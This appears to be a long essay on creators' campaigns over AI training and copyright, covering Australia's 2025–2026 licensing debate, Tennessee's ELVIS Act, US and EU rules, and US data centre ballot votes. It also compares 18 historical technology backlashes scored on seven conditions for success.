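In 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea of a copyright exception for text and data mining. Wolters Kluwer's *Australia’s Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining* lists it alongside the options of leaving the law unchanged and making licences easier to arrange. Australia has no general fair use rule like America's, so copying for AI training needs either permission or a specific exception.

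That October, musicians told a Senate committee that they should be paid. One said an opt-out would set individual artists "against global, billion-dollar companies". On 26 October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception. She said in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* that it would have let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". Mediaweek reports that Michael Miller, the executive chairman of News Corp Australasia, welcomed the decision because it would push AI companies to buy licences. The government repeated its position in April 2026, according to Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

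Rowland had refused only an exception that allowed free use. Her department continued to consult on a paid collective licence. *Copyright and AI*, a summary by the law firm MinterEllison, calls this the first real focus on such a scheme for AI in Australia.

### The data centre offer

By July 2026 AI companies had countered by offering the Australian government annual payments into a fund for creators, plus data centres worth tens of billions of dollars, in return for a copyright exemption (So, 2026, *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*). *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Anthropic among the companies and reports that the governing Labor Party was split. Josephine Johnston, chief executive of the Copyright Agency, which collects money for authors, publishers and artists, said a fund would leave creators dependent on "future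 governments' priorities and the tech sector largesse".

Creators and rights holders lobbied together. On 1 July writers and musicians, including the novelist Anna Funder and the singer Mahalia Barnes, went to Parliament House in Canberra with record labels, publishers, collecting societies and television broadcasters. ArtistDirect's *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms* (2026) quotes Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors, who said the technology companies were offering "chump change". The campaigners also published an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026). APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, led the effort.

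Two weeks later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, appeared to take their side. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) reports his promise that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control". He said this included control of the price, and added, "Anything less, is theft". *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'* (Jenke, 2026) reports that Annabelle Herd, head of the record labels' association, ARIA, told AI companies it was time "to get on with licensing".

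### The leaked options

On 15 September David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation paper called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options, a quota of deals and a form of extended collective licence. Later accounts of the government's plans also mention a central fund, which would work like a statutory licence, such as the compulsory one Congress gave piano-roll makers in 1909.

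| Option | What the AI company would do | What would happen to a photographer who made no deal |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence or fund | Pay into a central pool | The company could use her pictures, and she might claim from the pool |
| Extended collective licence | Sign with a body that represents her trade | The deal would cover her pictures although she never joined |
| Quota of deals | Sign enough agreements with rights companies | The company could use any picture she had not protected |

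Under both leaked options, creators who wanted to refuse would have to "digitally protect" their work. The photographer would therefore lose control of her work if she did nothing, and under a quota she might also get no money. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal spokeswoman, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". Her description was fair about the default but not about payment, since the exception that Rowland refused would have been free.

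That week Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training in Australia while the copyright barriers remained. Dean Ormston, the head of APRA AMCOS, replied that AI companies should say what they needed "and we'll negotiate a price".

Copyright law may affect investment less than the companies suggested. That same month, with the law unchanged, Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal, to lease part of a planned site in Queensland. Unless the law changes, it is expected to use the site to run its models and not to train them. The government may want both kinds of work, but the deal shows that existing copyright law does not keep data centres out.

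### The case for the licence options

Individual negotiation works poorly for people with few works and no lawyer. In a survey of rights holders by Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, 82.3% of respondents who might consider a deal with an AI developer said they could not license directly or were unsure whether they could. Screenrights has an interest because it might run the collective scheme, but its account of film rights is persuasive. A documentary may contain a script, a score and archive footage with separate owners. If each owner has to opt in, one who doesn't reply can hold up the licence for everyone. An extended licence would treat the lack of a reply as consent.

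The AI companies say that negotiating with every creator would be impractical. Rod Sims, the former head of the Australian competition regulator, replied in a November speech that supermarkets deal with far more suppliers, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). His comparison works well for publishers and record labels, but less well for the millions of people who each own a few photographs or web pages, because no company would find it worthwhile to contact them.

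Australia already has paid licences of this kind. Schools may copy books and broadcasts without asking each owner, and the Copyright Agency and Screenrights collect the money. But a generative model, unlike a school photocopying a chapter, could produce a rival textbook.

Voluntary licensing has also been slow to develop. APRA AMCOS told Parliament's AI committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. It blamed the companies, perhaps rightly, but if that is correct, the market that rights holders want to protect barely exists there. In its submission, the technology industry's association asked for "balanced" rules that would encourage AI development and ensure that rights holders are paid fairly (AIIA, 2025).

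In late October academics at the University of New South Wales proposed a possible compromise called Copyright Plus. UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) describes it as a framework that would treat creators better "without turning back the clock on AI". The name suggests an addition to copyright, which creators would accept more easily than a replacement.

### Two letters to the prime minister

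News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' group, published a letter of 19 October asking Albanese to reject the plans. About ten of the 63 signatories, including the Authors Guild and the Association of Illustrators, mainly represent individual creators. Most of the others are publishers' and record companies' associations or collecting bodies, and only two are Australian. The signatories argued that "flipping the default" would force copyright owners to rely on registries and website instructions that did not work, and would destroy the market for voluntary licences.

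They also said Australia would be out of step with the United States. That claim is shaky because American courts had not settled the question, and one judge had already ruled that training on legally bought books was fair use.

A second letter, dated 2 November, came from the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members range from individual artists to large companies. The coalition argued that a fund reserved for Australians would break Australia's trade agreement with the United States, which requires equal treatment for American owners. The government could avoid this by paying foreign owners too, but Australians might then get only a small share of the money. If the fund paid out $100 million a year in proportion to use, and Australian works made up 2% of the training data, Australians would get $2 million.

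Both letters also cited international copyright treaties, which allow exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner. As in the American fair use cases, each AI licence a publisher sells strengthens the owners' argument. The Digital Creators Coalition pointed out that Britain, Chile, Colombia and Hong Kong had considered weaker protection and decided against it, and that India did not go ahead with a statutory licence after creators, technology companies and the American government opposed it.

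Sims raised the possibility of a constitutional challenge to a new AI licence, since the Australian constitution requires "just terms" when the government acquires property. Record companies made a similar argument against a cap on what radio stations paid them, and lost in the High Court in 2012. But the cap had been part of their right from the start, whereas an AI licence would reduce a right that copyright owners already have.

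### "Not theirs to take"

In November APRA launched a campaign, "Not theirs to take", whose supporters include the Australian Society of Authors, ARIA and The Guardian. It asks people to sign a petition, write to their member of parliament and answer a poll. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026), from a think tank that opposes the government's plans, cites the News Media Bargaining Code as proof that Australia can stand up to technology companies. Sims had led the work on that code, which made Google and Meta pay Australian media companies about $1 billion. The code is a useful precedent for making AI companies negotiate, but the money went to media companies rather than directly to their journalists.

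*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) says that both Houses of the Australian Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August. On 20 November the firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a class action against AI developers, and four days later the committee published its final report. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee recommended a payment mechanism, with penalties for companies that do not comply. The committee also asked for disclosure of training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses.

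Bansal (2026), a lawyer, points out in *AI is learning from creators' work* that a payment scheme assumes training can go ahead, while a class action would claim that training needed consent. She summarises the recommendation as covering companies that train large language models in Australia. Read literally, it would not require companies that train elsewhere to pay, and it would leave out image and music generators.

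Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that Australia's opposition backed a new way to pay artists, while the music industry still opposed any change. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control. The government is still consulting and expects to publish draft legislation early in 2027.

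So far Australian creators, like the British, have only prevented a loss, perhaps temporarily. Large rights holders and well-known artists wanted the same outcome in October 2025 and July 2026, so neither decision shows which group had more influence. Within two months of the prime minister's promise, his government was consulting on plans that would have broken it. This fits the finding by Amenta and colleagues that protest affects the political agenda more than the content of a law.

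The coalition may divide if the government offers money without control. Bell (2026), a Melbourne lawyer, asks whether smaller creators would have meaningful bargaining power in a licensing market. A record label could do well from individual deals, while a freelance photographer might do better under a collective scheme that paid her something.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

American creators have had more success campaigning for laws on voices and faces than for laws on AI training. In April 2023 an anonymous songwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", sung by AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd. The singers had no copyright in the sound of their voices. Tennessee had protected people's names and likenesses since 1984, largely because of disputes over Elvis Presley's image, and its music industry asked the state to protect voices too.

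Tennessee's legislature unanimously passed the ELVIS Act, and the governor signed it on 21 March 2024. Since that July, singers have been able to sue over unauthorised imitations of their voices, and to sue companies that distribute software whose main purpose is to make them. A label with an exclusive contract can sue on a singer's behalf. Country stars and record companies campaigned together for the act, and few people in Tennessee stood to lose from it. The act created a new right, but it does not help a guitarist whose playing a company uses to train AI.

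The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationwide. Senators from both parties published a draft in October 2023, introduced the bill in July 2024 and introduced a revised version in April 2025. Actors, musicians and record labels support it. YouTube and OpenAI also endorsed the 2025 version, which protects platforms that promptly remove a fake after a complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that platforms would take down lawful parody to be safe. The bill has not become law. Congress acted faster on intimate deepfakes, which can harm anybody, and in May 2025 it required platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

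### Training data and state law

Other American bills address training. Adam Schiff's 2024 bill would require developers to give the Copyright Office a list of the copyrighted works they used to train a system before they release it. Peter Welch's would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had used their work. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's, from July 2025, would let people sue companies that train on their work without consent. Congress has passed none of them. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a general summary of their training data, but a novelist can't learn from it whether a company copied her book.

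Technology companies and their allies have tried to stop states from making such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions, then decided it would still endanger laws protecting children and artists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many state officials and child-safety groups had also opposed it, so musicians deserve only part of the credit, but the ELVIS Act gave a senator from the governing party a law from her own state to defend.

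In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them. The White House said that training AI on copyrighted work did not break copyright law, but that the courts should decide. It also supported a federal rule against unauthorised replicas and suggested letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. The companies would not have to bargain, however, and would have little reason to if the courts agreed that training was legal.

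### The European Union's disclosure duties

European developers have worked under an opt-out since the copyright directive of 2019, so campaigners there tried to make the opt-out enforceable. ChatGPT appeared while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and in 2023 the European Parliament added copyright rules for the models behind systems like it. Collecting societies, publishers, record companies and groups representing writers and performers lobbied for the rules. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, partly to help European companies such as Mistral.

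Since 2 August 2025, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must have a policy for respecting copyright, including opt-outs. The AI Act's preamble says this applies wherever the training took place, which would close the gap in British law, but the preamble is not binding. The company must also publish a summary of its training data, which under the official template names its main datasets and lists the websites it took most from, usually the top 10% by volume. A photographer could learn that a company had copied a large picture library, but probably not whether it had copied her own small site.

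About 40 groups of creators and rights holders said in July 2025 that these rules betrayed the purpose of the Act. Several large developers had signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they were already selling when the duties began.

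European campaigners won a new duty of disclosure, of the kind British creators had sought through Kidron's amendments, but no right to be paid. The opt-out belongs to the rights holder, so a session musician cannot use it if her label prefers to license the recording.

The 2019 directive requires the Commission to review it no earlier than June 2026. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution, by a large majority, asking for itemised lists of the works used for training and for payment to their owners. Parliament also rejected a flat-rate licence that would let companies train on everything, an idea close to the fund that AI companies offered in Australia. The resolution is not binding, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

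## Which conditions separated the backlashes that changed the rules from those that faded

Most of the creators' campaigns over AI are unfinished, so the table below compares 18 older backlashes whose outcomes are known. It scores each one on the seven conditions drawn from earlier research and gives its result. A question mark means the score could reasonably go the other way. A dash means the condition does not apply. The public never used gig mills or chose power stations, so those backlashes have no score for whether opponents acted before the public adopted the technology.

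| Backlash | Withholding power | Older organisation | Powerful allies | Access to the decision | Demand adopters could meet | Law on their side | Early action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English woollen workers, 1802–09 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | – | Parliament repealed the old laws |
| Framework knitters and Luddites, 1811–16 | No? | No? | No | Yes | Yes? | No | – | Law against the protesters |
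| Swing rioters, 1830–32 | No? | No | No? | No | No | No | – | No change |
| French painters, 1862 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No change |
| American composers, 1906–09 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | No | Payment |
| American theatre musicians, 1927–37 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No change |
| American recording musicians, 1942–48 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Contract terms, and laws against the union |
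| British musicians and radio, 1946–88 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No | Restriction and contract terms |
| Hollywood actors and writers, 1960 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Contract terms |
| New York printers, 1962–74 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes? | – | Contract terms |
| Wapping printers, 1986–87 | No | Yes | No | No? | Yes | No | – | No change |
| German composers and tape recorders, 1950–65 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Payment |
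| British record companies and home taping, 1981–88 | No | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No change |
| American film studios and Betamax, 1976–84 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No change |
| American record companies and file sharing, 1999–2008 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Restriction |
| West German opponents of nuclear power, 1975–82 | No? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – | Restriction |
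| French opponents of nuclear power, 1975–81 | No | No | No | No? | No | No | – | No change |
| European opponents of GM food, 1996–2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Yes | Restriction |

The table leaves out the campaign against SOPA because that campaign defended a technology, and the American levy on digital tape recorders because two industries negotiated it. It also leaves out the American campaigns against GM crops because their results differed by crop.

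### Scoring one case

The American recording musicians could withhold new records because only musicians could make them, and the companies' stockpile lasted about six months. Their union was decades older than the dispute. They had no powerful allies. The government sued the union, most people polled wanted legal action against its president, and the friendly British union could do little to the American companies. But the musicians were bargaining with the companies that would have to pay, and they asked for a fee on each record, which the companies could pay while continuing to record. The law was against them, since a federal court had ruled in 1940 that a broadcaster could play a record without paying the musicians. They also acted late, after people had been playing records at home for decades.

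The musicians' result is harder to score. They won their fund in 1943 and 1944, but by 1947 Congress had passed two laws against their union's methods. The case still counts as a success here because the test is whether a group gained a restriction, a payment or contract terms at any point. A stricter test would require the gain to outweigh the loss, and people would disagree about whether it did.

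### The close calls

The Luddites and the Swing rioters score "no" on withholding power, even though they stopped machines by breaking them, because soldiers could guard a workshop and owners could buy another machine. The Swing rioters' score is the least certain, since many farmers did without threshing machines for a decade. West German campaigners caused delays that cost utilities money, but mostly by going to court, which two other columns already cover.

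Some backlashes lost official support when they needed it. In 1830, magistrates advised farmers to give up threshing machines, but stopped after the home secretary reprimanded them. British ministers accepted a levy on blank tapes in 1986 and then dropped it. Both cases therefore score "no" on this condition.

The knitters had a union in Nottingham but little organisation in the villages where most of the machine-breaking took place. Hosiers could have met the knitters' demands for fair rates and better goods, but the Yorkshire croppers wanted the shearing frames gone.

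Access is hard to judge when it was mainly formal. The Wapping printers were in talks with a company that had secretly prepared to operate without them. French opponents of nuclear power could sue, but the judges looked mostly at procedure.

The column for existing law includes rights under a private contract, such as the New York printers' right to reset type. British musicians relied on a right that belonged to the record companies. European opponents of GM food benefited from an approval rule that let governments block a crop. The American composers are marked "no" because courts had ruled against them three times, although Justice Holmes thought they were right in principle.

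Closing Napster counts as a restriction even though people kept sharing files with other programs. The woollen workers fit none of the five outcome types because they ended with less protection than they started with.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Nine of the 18 campaigns gained something and nine did not.

| Condition | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
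| Withholding power | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Powerful allies | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Access to the decision | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Law on their side | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Older organisation | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Demand adopters could meet | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Early action | 3 of 7 | 1 of 4 |

Powerful allies and the ability to withhold something best distinguish the campaigns that succeeded from those that failed. All seven campaigns with at least one of these succeeded. Access looks necessary but not sufficient, since five campaigns that had it failed. Having an older organisation hardly distinguishes the two groups, although every union that won by striking had one.

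Making a demand that adopters could meet affected what a campaign won more than whether it won anything. All six campaigns that won payment or contract terms had made such a demand, while the three that won only a restriction had not. This is partly a matter of definition, because people who ask for a fee are more likely to get a fee than a ban.

Existing law helped only in combination with other conditions. Of the eleven campaigns with neither withholding power nor a powerful ally, all six without a law on their side failed, while two of the five with one succeeded. Those two, by the German composers and by the record companies against Napster, had also started early. The British record companies had the law on their side but started late, and they failed.

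Even that combination was unreliable. The German composers and the American film studios score the same on all seven conditions, but the composers won a levy and the studios lost their Supreme Court case by one vote. The electronics industry had organised consumers against the studios. The table has no column for the strength of the other side, which is probably its most serious omission.

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that public backlash against a technology usually leads to new rules, citing cars, television and the internet. Only half of the campaigns in the table led to new rules. Brookings was writing about harms to the general public, which politicians may find harder to ignore than a threat to one trade.

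### Scoring the present campaigns

The same questions give different answers for different groups of creators.

| Campaign | Withholding power | Older organisation | Powerful allies | Access to the decision | Demand adopters could meet | Law on their side | Early action | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual artists | No | No | No | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | No change |
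| Authors | No | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No | Payment for piracy, not for training |
| Screen unions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Contract terms |
| American session musicians | No? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | No change |
| British coalition | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Existing law kept |
| Australian coalition | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Existing law kept for now |

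The visual artists' campaign began early, but most illustrators had no union. Some artists want developers to license their work, which developers could agree to, but others want image generators gone, which developers could not. Whether existing law helps artists and authors depends on American courts, which have not settled the question. Authors have the support of publishers and newspapers, but the US government supports OpenAI.

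The session musicians could stop making new records, but the labels could still license the old ones. The musicians' claim to a legal right rests on a disputed clause in their union contract. Their resistance counts as early because people still listen to little AI music.

The British and Australian creators' coalitions don't fit the outcome types well. They wanted the law to stay the same, because the proposed changes would have weakened their copyright. No change was a defeat for the theatre musicians of 1930, who needed new rules. Defending a law is probably easier than winning a new one, so the coalitions' results are not comparable with the American composers' victory in 1909.

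### The data centre votes

Americans who oppose data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, have recently done much better than creators. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only one of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026), in Harwood, North Dakota, and 77% of voters overall rejected data centre development (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

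Campaigners had help from politicians in both parties. In Michigan, a Republican state representative who opposed data centres won a primary despite nearly $300,000 of opposing spending by groups tied to a power company, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*. In Ohio, the bipartisan group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten towns and villages, and all of them passed, according to Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. A network funded by AI investors spent millions on races across the country, with little effect.

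Local votes explain part of this success. In *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997), the economic historian Joel Mokyr models the decision to adopt a technology as a weighted average of the market's decision, the decision of an authorised group such as a parliament or court, and the result of a popular vote. The weights show how much society leaves to each method. Mokyr points out that a market registers a "no" badly. Somebody who dislikes AI pictures can refuse to buy them but cannot stop other people from buying them. In a town referendum, each "no" counts as much as a "yes".

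Creators mostly have to persuade judges, legislators or employers. A town could not give them a vote on AI training, because copyright is federal law in the United States. Tennessee was able to protect singers' voices because states largely control that area of law.

The votes were possible, though, only because a data centre needs a physical site. Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power*, made a similar distinction between reactors and computers. A country had to accept or reject nuclear power, and the reactors stood on a limited number of sites. People could use computers for some tasks and not others, so their objections rarely grew into a movement. Data centres give AI's opponents a fixed target, as reactors did for anti-nuclear campaigners.

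The voters also had more reason to care, since anyone might face a higher electricity bill but few of them earn a living from writing or music. They gave up little by refusing, because a town that bans a data centre can still use the chatbots that run on one elsewhere. European shoppers similarly gave up modified soya without noticing.

The results overstate how unpopular data centres are nationally, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and campaigners are most likely to collect signatures where they expect to win. Blocking a site can also move the industry rather than stop it. Bauer lists relocation among the effects of resistance, with a technology disappearing from one place and concentrating in another. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) notes that city restrictions matter much less than a state ban would. Banning data centres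 also doesn't give illustrators any say over who trains AI on their pictures.

### How far to trust the scores

The 18 campaigns are not a random sample. People remember the Luddites but forget disputes that ended after a few meetings, and even Gamson's random draw missed many forgotten groups. Ten of the 18 campaigns concern art, music or film, because those are closest to the creators' situation. Most of the 18 took place in Britain or the United States.

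Other collections of cases have the opposite bias. *Innovation and Its Enemies*, by the development scholar Calestous Juma, covers nine technologies over nearly 600 years, according to a summary of the book. They include coffee, margarine, mechanical refrigeration and recorded music, and nearly all of them overcame the resistance. Technologies that resistance stopped early are unlikely to have well-known histories.

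Eighteen cases are also very few for testing seven conditions. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and these campaigns cover at most 15 of them. If having withholding power made no difference, the chance that all five campaigns with it would be among the nine successes would be C(9,5)/C(18,5), or about 1 in 68. For powerful allies, the chance is about 1 in 24. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, but the theatre and recording musicians belonged to the same union, and the BBC gave way partly because of what that union had done in America.

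Hindsight is a bigger problem. Someone who knows that the Swing rioters lost is more likely to decide that their allies did not count. If every close call among the nine failures were reversed, two failures would have had withholding power and two would have had allies. Both conditions would still be more common among the successes, but they would no longer separate the two groups perfectly. Seven of the failures would have had access, so that condition would barely separate them from the successes.

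How successful a backlash looks also depends on when it is judged. The American composers' two-cent royalty and the New York printers' job guarantee both looked better at the time than they did decades later. Bauer doubts that researchers can cleanly attribute any outcome to resistance, because the effects of past resistance change how both sides behave next time.

The seven conditions may also be the wrong ones. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), by a researcher at Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, lists five ingredients of a successful movement. One of them, a "trigger event" such as the Chernobyl accident, is missing from the table. The response to Chernobyl was uneven, so a trigger event probably amplifies the other conditions.

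### Panic, self-interest or warning

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes alarm about new technology as a recurring cycle with four stages. The public becomes worried, and politicians exploit the worry but leave scientists to find answers. The scientists start from nothing because they have no theory left over from the last technology, and before they finish, people have moved on to worrying about something newer. In 1941 an American paediatrician concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, whereas many parents today would be pleased if their children listened to radio plays.

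Orben was writing about children and media, and her account fits some artists' complaints better than others. Sousa's fear for "the national throat" looks like a panic, but the theatre musicians were right to fear for their jobs.

Panics should also fade as people use the technology. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a psychological study, found that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Creators' objections seem to last longer. *Dream machine* contrasts the heavy support for licensing in the British consultation with a survey by Adobe, which sells AI tools, in which 86% of 16,000 creators said they used generative AI. Neither result reliably represents creators in general. But the Chinese painters whom researchers followed for five years also adopted AI and kept worrying about copyright.

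In a chapter called *Technophobia*, Bauer objects to treating worries about technology as an illness. Nineteenth-century doctors diagnosed people who reacted badly to railway travel or railway work with "siderodromophobia", which directed attention to the patient and away from the railway.

Mokyr thinks resistance is mostly rational. New machines reduce the value of skills that took years to learn, and older workers have little time to learn new ones. The winners could compensate the losers, but it is hard to identify them and measure their losses, so the losers turn to politics. Mokyr worries that they often succeed and everyone else becomes poorer. His examples include Bombay cotton workers in the 1920s and 1930s, whose unions fought more efficient methods while the city lost business to other parts of India.

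The first half of this argument describes the musicians and printers very well, but whether the second half holds depends on what people ask for. Record companies paid composers after 1909 and musicians after 1944, and the industry kept growing. Needle time, which limited the technology itself, probably deprived British listeners of music they wanted to hear. Mokyr also accepts that some resistance is useful, citing American aircraft makers after the First World War, who changed their designs so often that a cheap standard plane was slow to appear.

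Bauer thinks resistance works like acute pain, drawing the attention of the people in charge to a problem. Nuclear protest, for example, pushed safety standards above anything the industry had planned. In the abstract of *Towards a functional analysis of resistance*, he calls these ideas speculative, and they are hard to test because almost any protest can look like a warning afterwards. A warning also helps only if somebody deals with the problem, and in 1812 the government mostly responded to the Luddites by sending soldiers.

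In an interview with The Conversation, *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, Juma says that people resist the loss of income, identity, worldview or power rather than novelty. He says resistance grows when a few people seem likely to get the benefits while many bear the risks, and he recommends sharing both more widely. Royalties and residuals do roughly that, although they would not satisfy an artist who objects to losing an identity.

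### Guilds and rights holders

The economist Edoardo Campanella argued in Project Syndicate in 2023 that medieval craft guilds are a better comparison than the Luddites. Nobody can smash a digital tool, he wrote, and AI mainly threatens office workers, so it is unlikely to revive trade unions.

According to Mokyr, guilds fixed prices, set procedures for making each product, and limited who could enter the trade, and they used these powers against inventors. In 1855 Viennese cabinetmakers sued Michael Thonet, who had developed a new way of making bentwood furniture, because he was not a registered member of their trade. A court protected him by granting his workshop an imperial privilege. The historian S. R. Epstein has defended the guilds for passing technical skills from one generation to the next. Mokyr agrees that they did this but says they also blocked change.

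The comparison with medieval guilds fits Hollywood well, because the Writers Guild also sets minimum pay and has a say in how studios use AI. But its rules bind only companies that sign its contract, while a medieval guild could often stop outsiders from working. Illustrators and novelists cannot keep outsiders out, since anyone may publish a book. Campanella dismissed unions too quickly. The screenwriters and actors won AI terms by striking later that year.

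A harsher reading is that the creators' campaigns mainly serve large rights holders. A good deal of evidence supports this, including the record labels' AI deals and the publishers' share of the Anthropic settlement. Mokyr gives a reason to expect it. Owners of old machinery seldom fight new machinery for long, because they can buy into it. Similarly, a record label can sue an AI company one year and license its catalogue to that company the next, which a guitarist with no catalogue cannot do.

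The charge is weaker where creators bargain for themselves, as when studios owe an actor directly for using her digital replica. Small creators also have few other routes to influence, since having powerful allies was one of the two conditions that best separated successful backlashes from failed ones. Allies with their own reasons to help usually stop once they have what they want, so what creators gain depends largely on whether their share is written into the law or the contract before then.

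### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bauer estimated that public controversy in Europe began about 20 years after first commercial use for nuclear power, 12 to 15 years for information technology and 8 to 10 years for biotechnology. The ArtStation protest came four months after Stable Diffusion's release. Creators organised far faster than earlier objectors, but the technology also spread faster, and a lawsuit still takes years. Juma argues that machines can now learn some tasks faster than the people who do them can retrain.

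**Global supply.** A technology is harder to restrict when it can move elsewhere. Crowds could find a threshing machine because it stood on one farm, but a strict law on AI training in one country may move the work to another. File sharing likewise moved to other services after Napster shut down.

In 1984, even a few million video recorder owners were a political problem for the film studios. More than a billion people use AI, and they would be a larger problem for creators who demanded a ban, though probably not for creators who asked AI companies for payment.

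The closest precedents for AI companies using creators' work as an input are the composers whose tunes were put on piano rolls and the musicians who made records. Both groups won payment, but the musicians did so by refusing to make new records. That tactic could work less well against an AI company, which may need new work much less often than a record company did.
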